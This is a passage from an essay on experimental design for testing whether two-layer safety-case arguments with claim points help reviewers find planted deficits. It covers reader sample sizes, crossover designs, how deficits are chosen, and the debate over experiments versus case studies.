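Planting several deficits in the case reduces the number. If each reader's results were independent of one another, ten deficits would provide ten times as much information per reader. In practice, a sharp reader will find many deficits and a tired one will find few, so the results are correlated. With m deficits per reader and a correlation of ρ between any two of a reader's results, researchers can multiply n by [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m. This gives the following numbers of readers per group:

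| Deficits per reader | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 5 | 34 | 47 | 60 |
| 10 | 17 | 32 | 47 |
| 20 | 9 | 25 | 40 |

Nobody knows the true correlation, so the researchers would have to estimate it in a pilot. If it is 0.2, the group would need at least 34 readers, however many deficits were used. A case with 20 planted faults would also look odd to readers, who would soon realise that the faults were planted.

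Another way to reduce the number of readers needed is to have each one review two different cases, one in each format, so that readers serve as their own comparison. Half would start with the two-layer version. With five deficits in each case and a correlation of 0.2, about 27 readers in total would be enough, compared with 120 in the two-group design. This assumes that separation helps all readers about equally and that reviewing the first case does not change how they approach the second. *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering* (2026) describes a similar design, in which 14 participants used two versions of a process-modelling notation on four patterns, producing 56 data points for each version.

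The choice of deficits could bias the result. If all the deficits concern test reports and documents, the claim points lead readers almost straight to them, so some should be faults in the safety argument itself, such as a missing hazard. The researchers should also count false objections, because a reader who objects to everything will find every planted fault, and record the time taken.

This trial would not show whether authors disclose more weaknesses, because the researchers decide what each case contains. To test that, researchers would need to give several teams the same file of evidence, with known gaps, and ask some to write a single argument and others to write two. The teams would need days rather than hours. If Hawkins is right that process matters more than notation, this slower trial is probably more important, and it should include a third group that writes a single argument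 but has to search for challenges.

### Small communities and reasoned experience

Supporters of separation could reply that this standard is unrealistic. Few people review safety cases for a living, students may not read them as experienced assessors do, and no company wants to pay for the same safety case twice. Habli and colleagues make several of these points about safety case research generally. They also warn that controlling the conditions too tightly can remove important factors, such as the complexity of the system or pressure from a regulator. They prefer experiments in principle but think case studies in real industrial settings are more feasible, provided that researchers first state how they expect the method to work and compare that with rival explanations.

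They also say there are many good reasons, other than systematic experiments, to think safety cases might be a good idea. This seems fair, and it applies to some of the claims about separation. For example, a claim point by definition shows readers where to find the reasons behind a step, so we don't need a trial to establish that. We would need to test whether readers follow the link and notice when the reasons are poor.

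Arguments from experience are also mixed. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, for example, thought claim points made the two layers harder to read. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon raised a related worry about another refinement, that writing arguments in formal logic might limit who can read them. Using two layers may cause similar difficulty for readers who are new to the notation, and more reasoning is unlikely to settle how much.

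Separation is much easier to test than safety cases as a whole. To test whole safety cases, Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software and count software-related safety events over five years. To test separation, researchers could have readers look for planted deficits in an afternoon, using extracts from the published CERN case instead of confidential material. It seems possible to find 27 willing readers at the annual symposium on safety-critical systems held by the SCSC, whose working group recommends separation. Volunteers at a symposium would not behave exactly like a regulator's assessor spending weeks on a full case, and the benefit of a two-layer format might grow or shrink as the case gets longer.
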